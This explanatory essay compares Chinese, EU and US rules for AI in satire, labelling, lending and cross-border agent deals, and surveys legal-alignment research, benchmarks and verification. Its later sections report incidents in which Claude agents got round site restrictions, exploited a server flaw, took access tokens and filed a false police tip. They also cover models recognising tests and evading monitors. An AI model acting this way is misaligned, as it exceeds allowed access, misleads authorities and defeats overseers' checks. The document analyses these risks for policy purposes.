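In Shanghai, the chatbot would very probably refuse to write a joke about Xi Jinping. The national standard does not mention satire or the president, but it lists harm to the "national image" among its 31 risks. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by Georgetown's CSET of a draft companion standard on labelling training data, notes that safety there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A company unsure how officials will read such a joke will be cautious. The chatbot would still be expected to answer a factual question about how China chooses its president.

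Chinese and German rules are more alike when a user asks for a fake photograph of the president than when the user asks for a poem. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025) provide for both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. The EU also requires providers to mark AI-generated images, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. The United States has no general national labelling rule. A court might treat a compulsory label as forcing a company to speak, and Lawfare explains that the same disclosure rule can be much more or less likely to survive a legal challenge depending on how a judge classifies it.

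The last request comes from a bank, which gives an AI system a customer's personal data and asks whether to lend. All three countries forbid some kinds of discrimination here and entitle the customer to some explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons. In Germany, the EU's data protection law generally bars a lender from leaving such a decision entirely to a machine. There are exceptions, such as when the customer explicitly consents, but even then the customer can usually ask for a human to review the result. China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a right to an explanation and lets them reject a decision made only by a machine if it has a major effect on them.

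On this request, Chinese law is closer to German law than American law is. A system that rejected a customer automatically and sent an accurate list of reasons could satisfy the American rule but break the other two. The usual division between democracies and authoritarian states is therefore a poor guide to which legal codes will conflict, at least when companies make the decisions.

The prohibited grounds for discrimination also differ. American credit law covers marital status and income from public assistance, while China's generative AI measures include profession, region and health. Suppose the system gives long-distance lorry drivers lower scores because their income varies. An American lender could probably defend that as a judgment about income. In China, the provider of a public chatbot would have to consider whether doing the same was discrimination by profession.

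Testing for discrimination is also difficult because a bank can't easily tell whether its system disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing customers' ethnicity. The EU's 2026 amendment lets companies process this sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data isn't sufficient, and they must delete it afterwards. A shared test of whether credit systems are fair would need data that some countries let companies collect only in exceptional circumstances.

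A cautious company could handle all three requests by following the strictest rule everywhere. Its system would refuse to help with fraud, refuse to mock any head of state, and pass every loan to a human reviewer. It would break hardly any law, because neither Germany nor the United States requires a private chatbot to write satire, but it would impose Chinese limits on political humour on people in Berlin and Chicago. The satire laws differ mainly in what they permit, so a system can respect that difference only by allowing more in some countries than in others. Cases in which one law requires what another forbids arise more often when a single task touches two countries, for instance if a Chinese duty to report a user applied to data that European law protects.

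### What people in different societies consider right

To compare norms, researchers have to ask people about them or watch what they do. In the best-known attempt, *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues built a website where visitors decided who should die when a self-driving car's brakes failed. For example, the car might have to hit either an elderly couple or two children. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions in ten languages.

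Overall, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences varied, and the researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster was mostly Latin America, plus France and some places under French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern cluster.

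The results are less reliable than the large sample suggests. Visitors chose to take part, and many were young, educated men. The website also made them pick a victim. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, let people answer that a car should treat potential victims equally, and most did for characteristics such as sex and social status. Some of the differences between countries may therefore concern a choice people would rather not make.

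The experiment also illustrates how law and norms can differ within one society. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government concluded that self-driving cars must not select victims by personal features such as age or sex. A car that favoured the young, as the website's visitors did, would violate that guideline. A roadmap for respecting both German law and German norms would need to specify which takes priority when they conflict.

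Some evidence points the other way. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases where the records included a moral judgment, people considered the behaviour good.

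This is the best support for Craig Mundie's idea that there are shared beliefs for a machine to learn. But two societies can both admire loyalty to relatives and fair treatment of strangers, and still disagree about whether a manager should hire a cousin. The records mostly show what people praise. An AI system would also need information about which of these values people expect it to sacrifice when they conflict.

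### Whose values language models express

Language models learn from text in particular languages, so their answers might reflect some of these differences. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner, Piatti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They gave 19 models dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, in more than 100 languages, and compared the models' choices with people's. The dilemmas covered six characteristics, including age, sex, social status and the number of lives at stake. How closely a model matched human preferences varied considerably between languages.

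Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT standard psychological questionnaires in English and Chinese. Its Chinese answers put more weight on relationships and group membership, and less on the independent individual, than its English answers did. Baidu's model ERNIE showed the same pattern. GPT was also more likely in Chinese to recommend advertisements that appealed to people's ties with others. The researchers could shift the answers by telling the model to take the role of a Chinese person.

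This suggests that models can pick up local norms without anyone writing them down, which might encourage supporters of the roadmap. But a language is a poor stand-in for a society. People speak Chinese in Shanghai, Taipei, Singapore and Chicago, under four different legal systems. A user in Chicago who switched from English to Chinese mid-conversation might get advice based on different assumptions, even though their location and neighbours hadn't changed.

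The measurements may also be unreliable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed a lot with the format of the question. A model that agreed with one culture on some issues did not reliably agree with it on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. A model's score on a values survey is therefore weak evidence that it will follow a society's norms when a real user asks for something. This does not refute the finding on GPT and ERNIE, which was based on many different measures. All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may answer more consistently.

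### Agreement on words and disagreement about conduct

Experts from two countries can sign a statement that AI should be fair and still want opposite decisions from the same system. Suppose 100 people from each of two regions apply for a loan, and 80 in the first region and 60 in the second would repay it. A lender that could predict this perfectly might approve exactly those people and call that fair because everyone who would repay got a loan. Someone else might call the lender fair only if it approved the same share of applicants in both regions. If it approved 70 in each, it would have to refuse at least 10 people in the first region who would have repaid and lend to at least 10 in the second who would not.

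The lender can't settle which of these to choose by collecting more data. The answer depends on why the regions differ and who should bear the cost, and societies have different histories with these questions. Siddiqui and colleagues found that companies in both countries test their models for bias, but that the Chinese developer Baichuan acknowledged its models might not account for biases that matter outside China. For example, a model that passes every Chinese test for regional prejudice could still perform badly on race in Chicago.

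People can disagree even more about what "safety" means. The translators' note on CSET's draft shows that a Chinese official can consider a chatbot unsafe if it criticises the Party. An American would consider a chatbot dangerous if the government had prevented it from criticising a ruling party. Both could sincerely support a sentence about safe AI, and they would discover the disagreement only when they wrote down what the chatbot should reply.

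People disagree even about honesty, which seems a safer example and which Friedman lists as doxa, when the question is how much truth a sick person should hear. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy, Frank and colleagues, 1995) reports a survey of 800 people aged 65 and over in Los Angeles. About 87 percent of the European Americans thought a doctor should tell a patient about a diagnosis of metastatic cancer, compared with 47 percent of the Korean Americans. These attitudes have probably changed in 30 years, but everyone surveyed lived in one city, under one legal system. An AI system that applied "American norms" to a family's question about a dying grandmother would have to choose which group's norms to follow.

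This is a serious problem for using doxa as a fallback where no written law applies. Societies tend to write down the rules they agree on most strongly, such as those against theft and murder, so Mundie's adjudicator would seldom need doxa for them. It would need doxa for white lies, flattery, family duties and jokes, where people agree on the words but differ about what to do. Societies probably do share a few norms that written law doesn't cover, such as not tricking a frightened patient into buying an upgrade.

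## Whether AI systems can follow different legal codes and be checked

A country can publish every law it has without anyone knowing how to make an AI system obey them. Researchers in the young field of legal alignment are working on this problem. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe three directions for the research:

- Use the content of the law. An AI agent that marketed a product would avoid fraud just as a human salesperson must, whether or not fraud law formally applies to software.
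- Use lawyers' methods of interpretation. A company may tell its model to "uphold fairness" and add only a few examples. Judges have long practice in applying vague phrases, for instance by comparing a new case with decided ones.
- Use legal structures. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, sets out when an employee must ask for clarification and when they may hand a task to somebody else.

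A roadmap for local law depends mostly on the law's content, since that is what differs most between countries. Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a minimum. A system could obey every law and still harm its users' long-term wellbeing.

John Nay's 2022 paper *Law Informs Code* anticipated much of this. It compared instructing an AI system to writing a contract. Nobody can list every situation in advance, so lawyers rely on broad standards, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, and courts decide what those standards require in each case. Nay thought AI systems could learn from those decisions how to act on incomplete instructions.

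In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. The alternative is what they call "AI henchmen", agents that serve their owners loyally and break the law whenever they expect to get away with it. They think programmers no longer need to translate each statute into computer code, as earlier scholars mostly assumed they would, because models can now read statutes and judgments directly. Engineers could instead give agents a general disposition to obey the law and let them look up the details.

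They also prefer laws to a developer's own values, partly because elected legislatures make laws. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics concluded that the company was building its politics into its product.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). They disagreed about whether it was necessary for private companies. Some thought it would be enough to make a business liable for its AI agents' wrongs, much as an employer is liable for its staff. Others doubted this because insurers would end up paying, and cyber insurance does not seem to have made companies much more secure. Few disputed that lawsuits would be a weak deterrent for AI agents working for governments.

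Businesses have adopted AI systems without waiting to learn whether the systems can follow different legal codes and be checked. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone had a credible way to make them safe, and notes that the prediction has not come true.

### What "obey the law" leaves open

O'Keefe and colleagues care much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking, and they do not want agents to obey every law. Kolt and colleagues add that legislators write many rules expecting the police to enforce them only some of the time. Most people, and probably most lawmakers, would want a self-driving car to break the speed limit to get someone to a hospital in an emergency.

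The law is also often unclear. An agent that relies on its own reading might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it thousands of times before anyone objects. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores the chance of someone bribing the judge. Predicting rulings suits questions that courts regularly decide, but it suits Chinese rules on online content less well, because companies there have to worry mainly about how officials will read a chatbot's answer.

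If every agent followed the courts' latest interpretation, one judge could change the behaviour of millions of agents overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a panel of randomly chosen judges. An international roadmap would have to work with whatever approach each country chose, and some governments would welcome a way to change every agent's behaviour with one ruling.

Kolt and colleagues leave open which country's law an AI system should follow. The candidates they list include the countries where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. They also do not settle whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice.

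### Four ways to build in a country's law

German law generally forbids leaving a loan refusal entirely to a machine. A developer could try at least four ways of making a lending agent follow this rule in Germany but not in Ohio.

The developer could train the model to send German refusals to a human, by adding more German statutes, judgments and compliance manuals to its training text and then rewarding it for doing so. Users can't easily remove behaviour that comes from training. But training is expensive, and the model won't reflect later amendments to the law. A model trained on a hundred countries' rules may also mix them up and send an American borrower's application to a reviewer unnecessarily. Training a separate model for each country would reduce that risk but greatly increase the amount of testing.

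Using a written document takes much less work. AI companies write descriptions of how they want a model to behave and use them in training. They or their customers can also put shorter instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation. A bank could add the German rule to a system prompt in an afternoon. But instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous and sometimes contradict each other, and users often find ways to get a model to ignore them. No prompt has room for a whole legal system, so somebody has to choose which rules to include.

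With retrieval, the agent searches a legal database before it acts. This method keeps up with new laws better than the other three. But the agent has to notice that a task raises a legal question, which people focused on finishing a job often fail to do. It then has to find the court decisions as well as the statute, and act on what it finds.

The last option is a separate model for each country that checks what the main one proposes, like Mundie's trust adjudicator. Similar checks are already used for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says one advanced AI agent typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. But AISI warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. A checker can also miss a violation if it sees too little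 of the task. For example, if the lending agent recorded a refusal as "application incomplete", a checker that saw only that label would let the refusal through.

Some rules have a simpler solution. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent should need the same legal approvals as a human to use certain tools, such as a medical database. Likewise, the German bank could give its agent no way to issue a refusal, so that only staff could send one. Where this method works, it is probably the most reliable because it does not depend on the model's judgment. But it works only for clear-cut actions, so it could not enforce a rule about insulting the president.

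A developer would probably combine these methods, training the model to respect law in general and adding each country's rules through prompts, retrieval and a checker. All of them except the general training require the system to know which country's law applies. A user's language or internet address is a poor guide, since people travel and can disguise their location.

### What AI companies tell their models

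AI companies already tell their models to obey the law, but in general terms. Kolt and colleagues describe the main documents as they stood in 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable laws and ranks the rules they receive in a "chain of command". Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude borrowed some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. Google's usage policy applies to users instead of models, and forbids them to use its models for illegal activity. Meta's filter, Llama Guard, uses categories of harm based partly on law, such as violent crime and defamation.

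Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. Under this constitution, Claude should not help businesses act in clearly illegal ways against their users, such as by unlawful discrimination or data collection. Claude may also decline seriously unethical tasks as a conscientious objector, as long as it does not deceive or sabotage anyone.

An instruction to follow "applicable" laws does not specify which laws apply. Companies may have more detailed internal rules, but Kolt and colleagues found that the details of how law figures in the design of widely used systems are not public. A government that wants to know whether a chatbot applies that country's law or California's currently has to ask the company or test the chatbot.

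### How well agents obey the law

Most tests of AI and law measure legal skill, for example with bar exam questions. A system can answer legal questions well and still break the law while doing another task, so Kolt and colleagues want tests of how systems behave.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is such a test for EU law. It started with 60 ordinary requests, none of which asked for anything illegal, and expanded them to 600 by rewording. The requests covered data protection, discrimination, copyright, competition, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. Each model played an agent in a European organisation and could do every task lawfully or unlawfully, depending on the settings it chose for its software tools. For instance, a tool for exporting customer records might have a setting that included people who had never consented. A program compared the agent's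 settings with a list of unlawful choices, each with a citation to the relevant law, and failed the attempt if it found any.

The researchers ran each request ten times on seven models from 2025:

| Model | Developer | Lawful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 45.1% |
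| DeepSeek Chat v3 | DeepSeek | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Alibaba | 38.1% |

Even the best model broke EU law in about 9 attempts out of 20. The American models did slightly better on average than the Chinese ones, but the margins of error are around nine points either way, so the ranking is weak evidence of a real difference. Larger models did not do reliably better than smaller ones.

Lichkovski and colleagues then put the text of the relevant EU law into Gemini's instructions and told it to comply. This made almost no difference. If that result holds more widely, an agent that retrieves the right statute may still fail to follow it.

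The test has some serious weaknesses. Rewording the requests made many of them worse, and in one category the models used the necessary tool in only about 30 percent of attempts, so the researchers had to discard the rest. They looked only at an agent's first response, not at a long task, and they tried adding the law's text with only one model. Developers have since released far more capable models, so these scores are weak evidence of how today's agents would do.

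There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models on a comparable test. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (July 2026) still finds that existing benchmarks do not systematically test whether agents obey the law in real use. A roadmap would need a more specific test, in which the same request has different correct answers in two countries, because a very cautious agent could get a perfect score on EU law alone by treating every customer as a European.

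Some evidence comes from actual use. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' systems, including American government websites, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg story *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that in most cases Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used it to run commands there and complete its calculations. Another took access tokens from a local government's property map to reach data that the public normally has to pay for.

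Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to have seen "someone matching the description", though the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The police system marked the tip as spam.

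Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. They don't show how often agents break the law, because the company reported individual incidents rather than a rate, and some may not have been illegal. But they illustrate why an agent needs more than a list of prohibitions. Nobody had thought to tell the model not to submit false tips to the police, an instruction that a law-abiding person would not need.

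The tip also shows that human law is awkward to apply to software. In many places, knowingly giving the police false information is a crime. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content for a form, not trying to deceive anyone. A prosecutor would ask what a human suspect knew and intended, but O'Keefe and colleagues list how to answer that for an AI agent as an open question.

### A deal that touches four countries

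A manufacturer in Stuttgart asks an AI agent to buy electric motors from a supplier in Shenzhen. An American company built the agent and runs it on servers in Singapore. The agent agrees on a price, signs the contract, and sends the supplier a list of the manufacturer's German customers so that the supplier can ship the motors directly to them.

The contract itself is fairly simple because Germany and China both belong to a UN convention on international sales of goods, which governs such contracts unless the companies choose another law. Lawyers also have rules, known as conflict of laws, for deciding which country's law applies to a dispute. Kolt and colleagues think these rules are a good place to start for AI.

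The customer list is harder. EU data protection law covers it because the manufacturer is in Germany. Under that law, storing the list in Singapore and sending it to Shenzhen are both transfers that need safeguards. Singapore's data law also places some duties on the company that runs the servers, and Chinese law governs what the supplier does with the list once it arrives. A careful agent could probably satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point.

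Then suppose the US government has put the supplier on its main sanctions list and the EU has not. American law would generally forbid the American company to provide services for the purchase. But a 2021 Chinese law forbids organisations to help carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese firms, and lets those firms sue. The company that runs the agent therefore breaks American law if the agent goes ahead, and may be liable in China if the agent withdraws because of the sanctions. German and Singaporean law may well allow the purchase. A rule of following the strictest law doesn't help, because complying with American law may break Chinese law.

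"Obey the host country" does not settle this, because the agent has no obvious host:

| Follow the law where... | Law | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| the servers are | Singapore | The company can change the law by moving its computing |
| the developer is | United States | American law would follow American software everywhere |
| the user is | Germany | It overlooks the supplier and its staff |
| the effects are felt | Germany and China | It picks two laws, which may conflict |

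Friedman's version of the rule works reasonably well for an artificial hip because a patient is in only one place at a time, but an online agent can act in several countries within a second.

A roadmap could do better by choosing a law for each legal question, as lawyers already do, instead of one law for the whole agent. The contract might fall under the law the parties chose, and personal data under the law where the people concerned live. The agent might also have to stop and ask a human when two laws still conflict. This approach would be useful and is specific enough for engineers to build, but it would not remove the conflict over sanctions, because the human would face the same two laws. Courts in different countries may also disagree about which law applies, so the answer could depend on where somebody sues.

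### What to do about unjust laws

An AI system that follows each country's law will sometimes encounter an unjust law. Its designers have to decide in advance what it should do, because the same law may come up a million times in a week.

One option is absolute obedience, in which an agent obeys every valid law. Such an agent would be the easiest to predict and test, and no company would decide which laws count. Kolt and colleagues warn that letting systems choose which laws to follow could erode the equal application of law and eventually the rule of law. But they are clear that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Human disobedience has helped to change bad laws, and they worry about agents that never resist or question any law.

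Designers could instead set a floor of human rights and have the system disregard any domestic law that falls below it. The advantage is that the standard would come from international law, which governments wrote, rather than from a company. But it would be hard to agree on which rights to include. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States ratified it with reservations. Like the Council of Europe's convention, a floor that protected free speech would be hard for China to accept. China and the United States have both joined the conventions against genocide and torture and might accept a floor based on those, but it would not affect censorship or most surveillance.

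Under the third option, refusal without resistance, if an official told an agent to compile a list of dissidents, the agent would openly refuse. It would not put false names on the list, warn the dissidents or lock the official out of the computer. This limits the damage when the system's moral judgment is wrong, because people can see the refusal and do the work themselves. Anthropic's 2026 constitution takes much the same approach to unethical tasks.

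An AI agent's refusal is a weak safeguard if the official could simply download a model that obeys. But if a government came to rely on a few companies' agents for most of its work, it would face something close to a veto if all those agents refused an order. People might welcome that if the order were to round up dissidents, but much less so if the agents refused to collect a tax as unfair after a court had upheld it.

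Refusal also works better against some unjust laws than others. When a law requires someone to act, as with the list of dissidents, an agent can refuse by doing nothing. A censorship law requires silence, so an agent that does nothing is complying with it. The most it could legally do is tell the user that it can't discuss the subject, and perhaps that the law is the reason. Users would then at least know that something is missing, though some governments would forbid even that.

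Rival governments could probably agree on no more than a narrow floor combined with open refusal. This arrangement would stop AI systems from taking part in atrocities if developers could make them refuse reliably. It would not answer the objection that other countries would be endorsing censorship.

### What verification would need

A government can check quite a lot about an AI system without access to the developer's secrets. German regulators, for example, could buy a lending agent, send it thousands of invented applications, and see whether a human reviewed every refusal. For many ordinary products, a roadmap may require no other verification.

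A company that wants to cheat is much harder to catch. A developer could make an agent behave well whenever a request looked like a test, or change it in an update a week later. To detect this, inspectors would need more access than customers have. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to have a right to see the behaviour document and system prompt that a company uses, with trade secrets removed if necessary, and to learn which country's law the company has told the system to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that developers disclose which laws their agents are told to obey and how reliably they obey them. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the version they tested is the one on sale.

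The parties would need tests they all accept, perhaps in a common format that each country fills with questions about its own law. Each country would have to keep some of its questions secret, because developers tend to train for any test they can see. Lichkovski and colleagues held back some of their questions for this reason.

Someone also has to set the minimum score for passing. O'Keefe and colleagues would require an agent to reach such a score before it could be used in sensitive government work. Even an agent that acted lawfully 99 percent of the time would break the law 10,000 times in a million tasks. That failure rate might be tolerable for missing labels on pictures, but a hospital or a police force would need a far higher standard.

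Developers do not want rivals to see how their models work, and governments do not want foreign testers to learn what their own agencies use. The work of Bucknall and colleagues suggests that countries could share written procedures more safely than direct access to models. Auditors trusted by both sides could run the more sensitive tests at the developer's premises and report only the results. Records of real use would be better evidence than any test, but they contain customers' personal data, and the EU and China both restrict sending such data abroad.

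Tests also reveal less when a model suspects it is being tested, as Bengio and colleagues noted in the Singapore Consensus. AISI's December 2026 findings add to this concern. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, argues that unless researchers can detect a model that is hiding its aims, rules that require law-following may reward systems that merely imitate it.

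Inspectors could rely less on tests and more on monitoring agents at work, but that also becomes less reliable if AISI is right that agents are getting harder to monitor. Anthropic had full access to its own model, but it did not discover the false tip submitted to the Philadelphia police on 18 July until 28 September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A foreign inspector with a fraction of that access would probably do worse, so a roadmap would also need a duty to report incidents. The US government now requires AI companies to notify the people and organisations that such incidents affect.

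Verification would be weakest for governments' AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues think it matters most that these agents follow the law, because immunity often protects officials from lawsuits and the threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent. But countries are unlikely to let rivals test the agents used by their police or tax offices. Each country's own courts, legislature and auditors would have to check them, and these are far more independent in some countries than in others.
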